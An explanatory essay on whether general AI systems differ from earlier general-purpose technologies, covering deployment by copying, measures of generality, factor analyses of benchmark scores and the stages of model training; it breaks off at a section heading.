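# How General AI Systems Are, and How Fast They Can Be Deployed Worldwide

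## The argument that AI differs from earlier technologies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which would otherwise take human judgement, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or reading a medical scan. People who expect AI to matter more than earlier inventions often point to two properties. A single AI system can do competent work in many unrelated fields, and its developer, having built it once, can run it for users around the world without building it again. Each property has precedents, so the case for novelty rests mostly on the combination. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

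1. One AI system does competent work in many dissimilar fields.
2. Its developer trains it once and can then copy it cheaply.
3. Chips and networks already in place can run the copies for users anywhere.
4. So the system's effects can reach many sectors and many countries at the same time.

The last line is a conclusion about what is possible. A system could have all the properties listed above that line and still spread slowly, because firms need time to reorganise around the system or a government forbids it.

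### Basic vocabulary

A model is the trained AI system itself, apart from the product around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a user interface to OpenAI's models (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*). A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and a computer can store and copy them as a file. Training is the computation that sets the weights. For a language model, the computer adjusts them over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next word well, and developers then refine the result. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Models read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, working on its own task.

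A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models that pose "systemic risks" at 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of that amount. Analysts state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity, so that they can add up data centres that hold different chips.

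### What earlier technologies lacked

A seed drill only sows seed, and a second farm needs a second drill. AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind unit beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a more instructive comparison because it was software, and anyone with the file could have copied it. But every copy would only have played Go, and cheap copying does little for the wider economy when the thing copied has one use.

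Steam and electricity, by contrast, were useful almost everywhere, but people had to install them one site at a time. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, and electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years. Yet David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

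Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a central shaft, with belts running from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the move to a separate motor on each machine, which took from 1880 to 1930. This saved energy, but the larger benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. Owners also needed power lines and credit, and *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, links delays in adoption to both. By 1930 electricity provided 80 percent of the power in American manufacturing. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that steam also had a large effect on productivity after a substantial lag.

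Andrew McAfee of MIT, who wrote on the question as a visiting fellow at Google, thinks generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) can skip most of this wait. Stackpole summarises his reasoning in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*. Earlier technologies needed new infrastructure such as transmission networks, whereas people can use generative AI on internet-connected devices they already own and instruct it in ordinary language. This is a good argument about users' access to AI, but a weaker one about the computing capacity needed to serve them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has committed more than $600 billion over a decade to about eight partners in its build-out of computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a report on the news site bdnews24. Spending on that scale suggests that the chips it needs are not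 already available.

Still, the chips are shared in a way that factory motors never were. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) note in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, so the same machines can run many copies when training ends. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats the number of copies as a key quantity because it determines how much work a new model can do on the day it is ready. That number depends on how much computation the model needs. If a model needs a hundred times more computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

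Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that because AI systems can be copied, unlike the skills of human workers, doubling the computation used for AI can more than double output. They assume that twice the inference yields twice the output, and that within limits a developer can trade training against inference. Output is then proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the computation used for inference, T is the computation used for training, and c is the number of factors of ten of inference that one factor of ten of training can replace. Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, an economy that doubles both kinds of computation gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. This result assumes fixed prices, and training can typically be traded against inference over only a few orders of magnitude, so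 it describes a tendency over some range of growth.

### Why breadth alone is not new

Economists call inventions like steam and electric power general-purpose technologies. The usual definition, from *General purpose technologies "Engines of growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995), is that such a technology is pervasive, keeps improving, and prompts complementary inventions in the industries that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau take pervasiveness to mean that the technology spreads to most sectors, and improvement to mean that it should keep lowering costs. The complementary inventions matter because they encourage further improvement in the original technology. A better electric motor makes it more profitable to design machines around motors, and demand from the makers of those machines makes it more profitable to improve the motor again.

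Scholars have proposed many technologies as general purpose technologies. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists dynamos, computer platforms, a recombinant DNA technique, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing among the candidates. Being useful in many sectors would therefore not by itself set AI apart from earlier technologies.

AI may be general in a new way. Electricity could drive many kinds of machines, but each machine was specialised, such as a loom for weaving cloth or a lathe for turning metal, and someone had to design and install it. Computers moved the specialised part into software, but programmers still had to write separate programs for tasks such as payroll and typesetting. The first premise concerns a single trained model, which can draft a letter and write a program with the same weights. The economists' definition neither requires this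 property nor rules it out, because a technology can qualify even if no single device in it is versatile.

### Amodei's four grounds

Dario Amodei, chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a detailed case for a difference in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). His subject at that point is jobs. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and very few do now, yet the workers whom machines displaced found other trades. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, and he gives four grounds:

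- Speed: in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all the code of some engineers, and people adapt more slowly than that.
- Cognitive breadth: AI will cover a very wide range of human mental abilities, perhaps all of them, so that a worker who loses a job in finance may find consulting and law disrupted at the same moment.
- Advance up the ability ladder: AI tends to improve from the level of weak performers to that of strong ones across many tasks, so it may hit people of lower ability in every occupation, whom retraining helps less.
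- Ability to fill gaps: developers collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next model on them, so the leftover work that usually keeps people employed beside a machine may vanish, often within months.

"Speed" in this list means how fast models improve, not how fast they reach users. The essay discusses copying earlier, in Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", a system he thinks may be one or two years away. He supposes that the resources used to train such a system could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he ties the number of instances to the projected size of computing clusters around 2027. These figures are part of a forecast about a future system and should not be read as a description of current ones.

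His evidence is uneven across the four. For speed he cites programming at his own company, and for gap-filling he cites image generators, which once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers but soon stopped. His claims about breadth are mostly predictions. Breadth and gap-filling are also in some tension. If developers have to find each weakness and gather tasks to repair it, then part of a model's breadth comes from piecemeal work, a little like wiring one factory after another. But each repair reaches every user of the next model.

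Amodei has a large commercial interest in the claim. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, so a model that substitutes for labour in general would have the largest possible market. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, as *Anthropic's IPO* reports, and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading on the Nasdaq. Its seven co-founders direct a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters. Amodei's essay dwells on dangers that a seller might prefer to leave out, and his commercial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for measurements made outside the company.

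### Two doubts about the difference

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the idea that AI is a break from earlier technologies. Its *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) traces a steady development from Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, through the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s and the turn to statistical methods in the 1990s, to AlphaGo. It attributes the recent leap to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing, not to a fundamental breakthrough in ideas. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity, or even that of the internet between 1995 and 2020, and notes that nearly every complex field still needs human oversight. It also wants to show that stringent regulation is unwarranted.

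The account of AI's origins is accurate, but a technology with a long history can still acquire new properties when it reaches a certain scale. Cheap cloud computing, which ITIF offers as part of the ordinary explanation, also lets a developer serve distant users quickly. The comparison with electricity concerns the eventual size of the effect, and AI could have a much smaller total effect than electricity yet still reach more places at once. ITIF's remark about oversight is a stronger objection, because a model that needs a competent person to oversee it in every field is general in a weaker sense than the first premise suggests.

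In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova called it "premature" to label AI a general-purpose technology, mainly because they see it as an infrastructure of interlocking parts, whereas economists devised the concept for individual, stand-alone technologies. They also distinguish between having many uses and being widely used, and grant that AI had many uses, though most of the economy relied on it only a little. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 percent of American job postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1 percent in construction. A Census Bureau survey of about 4.6 million firms found that 2.8 percent were using or testing machine learning in 2017, and no other kind of AI was more common.

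Some economists add that a general-purpose technology should have no close substitute. Vannuccini and Prytkova hold that AI fails this test too, because most firms could have gone back to their older software or to human staff without much disruption. They saw even AI's rapid improvement as the joint result of advances in chips, data and algorithms. They therefore prefer to call AI a large technical system, a view they kept in the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (2024), which likens AI to the internet.

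Their adoption figures predate ChatGPT, and newer figures are higher. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which roughly 17 percent of American firms used some form of AI in March 2026. This survey differs from the older one, so the two numbers do not give a growth rate, but the change is probably too large to be explained by wording alone. Lightcast data show that the share of job postings in the information sector that mention AI skills rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 31 percent in May 2026, compared with an average of 7 percent across all sectors. Baily and colleagues conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), likewise finds that generative AI appears to show all three defining features, and warns that productivity gains may not be immediate.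 There is therefore much less reason than in 2021 to doubt that AI meets the definition, although the gap between 31 and 7 percent suggests that use is still concentrated.

The idea of AI as a system has held up better. If a model is useful only together with chips, data and networks, copying its weights is only one step in deployment, and a shortage of any of the other parts can delay it. For this reason, Vannuccini and Prytkova expected the main delays to come from supply, whereas electricity had been delayed because its users had to rebuild around it.

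They also described neural networks as tied to the task they perform, whether vision, language or games, with only rare and partial exceptions. That was a fair account of most systems then in use, but if it had stayed true, the argument's first premise would have been false. Five years later, Baily and colleagues described models that take in text, images and sensor readings and can direct the joints of a robot.

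## What generality means and how it is measured

A model that can draft a contract, interpret a photograph and steer a robot is clearly more general than AlphaGo. It is harder to say how general it is, or whether its successor is more general or simply better, because researchers use the word "generality" for at least three properties:

- Range: how many kinds of task a system does well.
- Evenness: how little its competence varies between kinds of task.
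- Learning efficiency: how little experience it needs to become competent at an unfamiliar task.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. An assistant that does a thousand simple things and nothing difficult is even but not very capable. A model may pass exams in fifty subjects and still need a huge number of examples to learn another. The first premise of the argument, that one system works competently in many dissimilar fields, is a claim about range. Evenness also matters because it affects whether a firm can leave the system unsupervised, and learning efficiency matters for work with little training data.

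### Range

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes a scale that compares a system's performance with that of people and treats generality as a separate dimension. It defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in the 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

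A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the general systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

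A system could match the median skilled adult on "most" tasks and be very poor at the rest, so even a high level on this scale does not imply even performance. The scale also has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general, for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. Its "general" category includes learning new skills, so the concept of range already includes some learning efficiency.

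The choice of threshold can also change which of two systems has the wider range. Suppose two models take the same four tests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 100, 100, 60, 20 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Tests with a score of at least 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Tests with a score of at least 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 20 |

Model A has the wider range if a score of 50 is good enough, so an employer who needs a first draft of everything would choose it. An employer who needs expert work in two fields would choose Model B, which has the wider range when the work demands 80. The two models are equal under a third definition. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected, or average, performance over a whole set of tasks. The paper adds that an average cannot distinguish a model that fails only trivial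 tasks from one that fails only the hardest.

### Evenness

The standard deviation of a model's scores, which is 0 for Model A and 33.2 for Model B, is the obvious measure of evenness, but it can mislead. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) give an example in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Two agents average 0.625 on six tasks. The first scores something on every task, with a variance of 0.016, while the second fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203. The first agent looks more general by this measure, but the second looks more general when the items that make up each task are sorted by difficulty. The second agent gets the easy items right and fails the hard ones, while the first fails every item from one of four subject areas, including the easy ones.

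The raw variance of test scores is a flawed measure of generality because a 75 on one test may not represent the same achievement as a 75 on another, and because the result depends on how the tester groups items into tests. For example, a model whose profile looks even when programming counts as one test may look like a specialist when it counts as six.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. That level can be low. Their measure takes four steps:

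1. For each level of difficulty h, find ψ(h), the share of items at that level that the system solves.
2. Add up these shares over all levels of difficulty. The result is the system's capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
3. Repeat the sum with each share multiplied by its difficulty: M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh. For a given capability, M is larger when more of the successes come on hard items.
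4. Compute the spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²). Generality is 1/S.

A system that solves everything up to difficulty d and nothing beyond it has Ψ = d and M = d²/2. Its spread is zero, so its generality is infinite. If the system misses some easy items and solves the same number of harder ones instead, its capability stays the same but M and the spread both rise.

Suppose each of the four tests has items spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 100, and a model solves every item up to its score. Model A then has Ψ = 70 and M = 2,450, so S = 0. Model B solves every item up to difficulty 20, three-quarters of the items from 20 to 60, and half of those from 60 to 100. Its capability is 20 + 30 + 20 = 70, the same as Model A's. But its M is 3,000, so S = √(6,000 − 4,900), or about 33.2, and its generality is about 0.03. For comparison, a model that solved 70 percent of the items at every difficulty would have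 a spread of 45.8. Model B's spread equals the standard deviation of its scores only because all four tests in this example share one scale of difficulty.

Evenness in this sense makes a system predictable. If a fully general system solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a user who can judge difficulty knows which tasks to give it. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing series of letters, two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed simple ones with other patterns. These two programs scored well on capability but were less general than most of the people.

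The measure depends heavily on how testers define difficulty. They can derive it from the task itself, for instance from the number of items to remember, or from how often other systems or people fail. If they base it on how often other language models fail, tasks that expose a weakness shared by all models will be rated as hard, and the weakness will not count against any model's generality. The same weakness would show up as a gap if testers based difficulty on how often people fail.

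### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that test scores are the wrong way to measure intelligence. As Krakauer summarises the objection in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, measure skill, which a developer with enough training data can produce without producing any general ability to reason. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this view, a chess program that needed a thousand times more games to become as strong as another is less intelligent. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of ability.

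Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make a related distinction between the skills a system has and its potential to acquire others. Their experiments measure only the skills it already has.

Chollet's objection weakens the claim about range less than it might seem, because a model has to learn a skill only once, during training, and every copy then has it. In fields with plenty of text and worked examples, a model that learns inefficiently may do as well as an efficient one if it is trained on enough data. The objection matters more where the relevant knowledge is private or new, such as a particular firm's procedures, because the developer cannot train the model on it in advance.

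In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, disagreed in public about whether any intelligence is general. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people are good at dealing with the physical world and with one another, and they think of themselves as general only because they cannot conceive of most of the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was mostly about vocabulary, and that a system that can compute something in principle may be hopelessly inefficient at it in practice.

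By generality, LeCun meant the share of all possible problems a system can handle, while Hassabis meant what a system could learn with unlimited resources. The economic argument depends instead on the tasks people want done, which are a tiny part of all possible problems. A system could do a large share of those tasks while being as specialised as LeCun says people are.

### A profile of ten abilities

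A profile avoids the need to choose one definition, because it reports a system's abilities separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

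| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but whether GPT-5 is more even than GPT-4 depends on the measure. When each ability is rescaled to 0–100, the standard deviation across the ten rises from 27 to 31 points, which suggests that GPT-5 is less even. But the number of abilities with a score of zero fell from four to one. GPT-5 scored above zero on several abilities where GPT-4 had not, and it improved greatly in mathematics and reading, but three abilities did not improve at all.

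The total is an average, so it can hide a serious gap. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory storage would score 90, even though it could not retain anything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and a different weighting would give different totals. They also leave out motor skills and say that their score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5, which scored 57, is no longer a leading model, so that figure does not show how the best AI performs now.

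A taxonomy of human abilities may also not suit machines. The ten abilities come from studies of how people differ, and models may not differ in the same ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another taxonomy of human cognition, on the grounds that existing efforts don't cover its full breadth and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have a much older way of studying general ability, which starts from differences between many individuals. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, to account for it. Researchers now apply the same family of methods to AI, with models in place of people. The simplest version, principal component analysis, goes as follows:

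1. Make a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. Put the tests on a common footing. From each score, subtract the average for that test, then divide by the test's standard deviation.
3. Compute the correlation r between every pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores on two tests rise exactly in step from model to model, and 0 if they have no linear relation.
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first component, and the usual headline figure is the share of the total variance that it explains.

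If every pair of the K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the total variance. The denominator is the total variance, since each test contributes 1 after the rescaling. The numerator is the variance of the first component, which weights the tests equally. Each test contributes its correlation of 1 with itself and r with each of the other K − 1 tests. With four tests, the component explains 3.7/4, or 92.5 percent, of the variance when r = 0.90 and 57 percent when r = 0.43.

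The formula gives 25 percent for four tests with no correlation, so the baseline is 1/K, not zero. Using fewer tests also inflates the result: a correlation of 0.5 gives 62.5 percent with four tests but only 54 percent with twelve.

### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed models from the GPT-3 era. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used scores from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) has the largest recent set of commonly used benchmarks, with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Krakauer, at the Santa Fe Institute, compiled published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025 and also split them by date.

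| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% by one factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% by one component |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% by one component |
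| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% by one component |

Krakauer reports the 66 percent figure as Ilić and Gignac's result. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies differ in method and in number of tests. The first component also includes some variation specific to single tests, whereas factor analysis proper is meant to count only the variation that tests share.

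In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores. Average correlations allow a fairer comparison with models because they don't automatically rise or fall with the number of tests. Ilić and Gignac put the average for people at about 0.45 to 0.50, while Krakauer finds an average of 0.82 for models across eight benchmarks, with all 28 pairs positively correlated. Scores on different tests are therefore more closely related in models than in people.

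Burnell and colleagues are the exception in finding three factors, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension and the prediction of text. The three still correlate with one another to varying degrees, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. With only 29 models, their main analysis fitted the data rather poorly, although they checked it with a second method. They also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on predicting text. The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests. Few people who use a model for work care how well it predicts raw text, and without those tasks the results might look more unified.

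### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He thinks it rose because all the leading companies were training larger models on more data, and fell because some models then specialised, either through separate training in code or by working through long chains of reasoning before answering.

The drop from 92 to 64 percent is weak evidence for this. In the earlier period the mean correlation was 0.90, and the formula for equal correlations gives almost exactly the 92 percent he reports. In the last period, which contains only four models, the mean was 0.43, and the formula gives 57 percent. The actual figure is higher because the correlations were unequal.

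To see what chance can produce, Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between tests. With seven models and four tests, 5 percent of the shuffles still gave a first component that explained at least 64 percent of the variance. With only four models, chance could produce an even larger first component, and Krakauer says his procedure cannot be applied to so few.

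The two middle periods make a better comparison. On a set of five tests, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92 percent to 77 percent. These models came out within months of one another, so general progress over time cannot explain much of the difference. Krakauer also finds a turning point in early 2024 (p = 0.004) when he adds models in order of release, but he cautions that successive values in this series share nearly all their data. A modest weakening during 2024 is plausible, but seven models in each period are too few to establish it.

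He also concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the arithmetic supports this less well. His evidence is that after he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are negative, with a mean of −0.24. But that component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero across the tests, and a surplus on one test requires a deficit elsewhere. If the remainders are of similar size, this alone forces an average correlation of about −1/4, whether or not any real trade-off exists.

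Scores on competition mathematics still correlate positively with scores on difficult science questions (0.59), as do scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming exercises (0.53). This suggests a distinction between solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps accurately, which would be mild specialisation within a strong general tendency.

### Why the models improve together

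Progress over time explains some of the general factor, but not all of it. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across a sample that runs from old models to new ones. Krakauer estimates that release date accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each test's scores. When he removes a straight-line trend over time, the first component still explains 77 percent of the variance on the five-test set, down from 90, and every correlation remains positive.

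Model size is another possible explanation for the dominant factor in such studies. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for the number of weights in a model, which has no equivalent in human populations. When he accounts for size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappears. Ilić and Gignac also find that larger models score higher on their general factor, with diminishing returns. If the factor mostly reflects size, that would undermine the idea that it is a distinct mental capacity, but not the claim about range, because making a model larger would still improve it at many unrelated tests at once.

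Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text and tune their models for well-known benchmarks, as Krakauer notes, so high correlations could reflect shared preparation as much as shared ability. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning knowledge and expertise gained in training. The correlations alone cannot settle the question, because they would be positive in either case.

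### What the tests leave out

The tests behind these figures are mostly text. Ilić and Gignac chose theirs to represent reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and included no tests of vision or memory. A factor common to twelve written tests is weak evidence of how well a model will handle diagrams.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks from neuropsychology, each in a written and a visual form. The models did better with text on all three. In one task, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid opening the same box needlessly. In one version of this task, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the images came with a written description that added no new information. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who played.

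Models' average scores on the three tasks correlated strongly with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.86). But scores on one visual task, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, barely correlated with those benchmark averages (0.09). Both figures are imprecise because they come from ten models at most, but they suggest that the general factor would look weaker if more of the tests were visual.

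The analysis cannot use tests that every model passes or every model fails, because scores that don't differ between models can't be correlated with anything. So if no current model could do some ordinary task, a general factor would not reveal it.

### Why a general factor does not make a model even

Models can be very uneven even when there is a perfect general factor. Model B, for example, scored 100, 100, 60 and 20. If its two predecessors scored 90, 90, 50 and 10, and then 95, 95, 55 and 15, every score rises by five points from each model to the next. All the correlations between tests are then exactly 1, and the first component explains 100 percent of the variance. Yet each model scores 80 points lower on its weakest test than on its best.

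This is because the second step of the method subtracts each test's average score, which removes information about how hard each test is for the models and keeps only how the models compare with one another. A general factor therefore supports the prediction that a model which outscores others at law will probably outscore them at programming too, but not that it is as good at programming as it is at law.

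A group can also lack a general factor and still include very general individuals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave maze puzzles to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance. Yet some of those people were very general by their measure, because they solved the mazes consistently up to a certain difficulty. A general factor also doesn't imply high ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that it appears among people at all levels of ability, and that the same might be true of AI systems.

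### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its statistical method estimates a capability level for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, where the slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. It chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, if results from enough other models connect their benchmarks.

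Combining benchmarks into a single index is reasonable because their scores are strongly correlated. If one component explains three-quarters or more of the differences between models, a single number will usually rank them sensibly, and a steady rise in the index is good evidence that models are improving on the benchmarks overall. An index is also less likely than any single test to reach a ceiling, because harder tests can still measure progress after scores on easier ones reach their maximum.

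The index, though, gives almost no information about breadth. It reduces each model's profile to one number, so Models A and B could have similar values. A model can also raise its index through large gains on some benchmarks without improving on others. To judge evenness, an analyst would have to check where a model does much better or worse on the separate benchmarks than its index predicts. Even that would cover only the abilities for which someone has built a benchmark and tested enough models.

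## How one training run produces skill in many fields

How a model became good at both law and programming affects how well it will do in a field nobody has prepared it for. A benchmark can measure both skills but not how the model acquired them. The single training run in the argument's second premise is a series of stages that all adjust the same weights.

### Four stages of training

Next-token prediction comes first and uses by far the most text. The computer feeds the model passages from web pages, books and programs. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Many models also learn from images, which software first converts into a form the model can process alongside text.

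Predicting varied text takes knowledge of many subjects. In the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to see that "it" is the suitcase. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* reports that early versions of ChatGPT got this wrong and later ones got it right. It conjectures that text prediction worked so well because the task was hard enough to force a model to learn about the world, and the data were free and plentiful. Fields that people rarely write about, or whose records are private, gain least from this stage of training.

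After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good responses, which makes it better at applying what it learned in pretraining. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* that earlier research found that performance on unfamiliar tasks depends more on the number of distinct tasks in the training set than on the number of examples of each. Instruction tuning adds few new facts, so the model still has little knowledge of fields that the pretraining text barely covered.

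Reinforcement learning dispenses with model answers and uses a score instead. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. The computer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
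4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This stage does least for tasks that the model never gets right and for fields where answers are hard to check. Developers can partly overcome the second limit by using a model as the checker. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a small one for science questions with free-text answers.

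Finally, developers train the model to use software made for people. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to open a spreadsheet. A program carries out the command and returns the result to the model. The office tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used fall into 27 categories, including calendars, slides and browsing, and a successful attempt at one usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of command and result. Manual work gains least from this stage because little of it is done on a computer.

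### Transfer and coverage

Coverage and transfer are two simple explanations of why a model that has gone through these stages is good at so many things. Coverage means that the model is competent in a field because its training data included that field. Transfer means that training in one field improved it in another. If breadth comes only from coverage, the model will do badly in a field absent from training, however good it becomes elsewhere, but if transfer is strong, it will improve there too.

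Transfer to a field missing from the training data is hard to test, because the data covers a large share of the internet and it is difficult to show that a field is absent from it. Experimenters usually leave a field out of only the later stages of training. If scores in that field still rise, the model may have gained a skill that carries over, or the later training may have made it better at using what it had already read about the field. Researchers call the second effect elicitation. It looks like transfer, but it works only in fields that the earlier training data covered.

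A model's skill in many languages can come from both broad training data and transfer between languages. In *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Pires, Schlinger and Garrette took a model already trained on text in 104 languages and trained it further on a task in only one. It could then do the task in other languages, including some with a different script. The skill had transferred, but the original text had covered all these languages, and transfer worked best between languages with similar structure.

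### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

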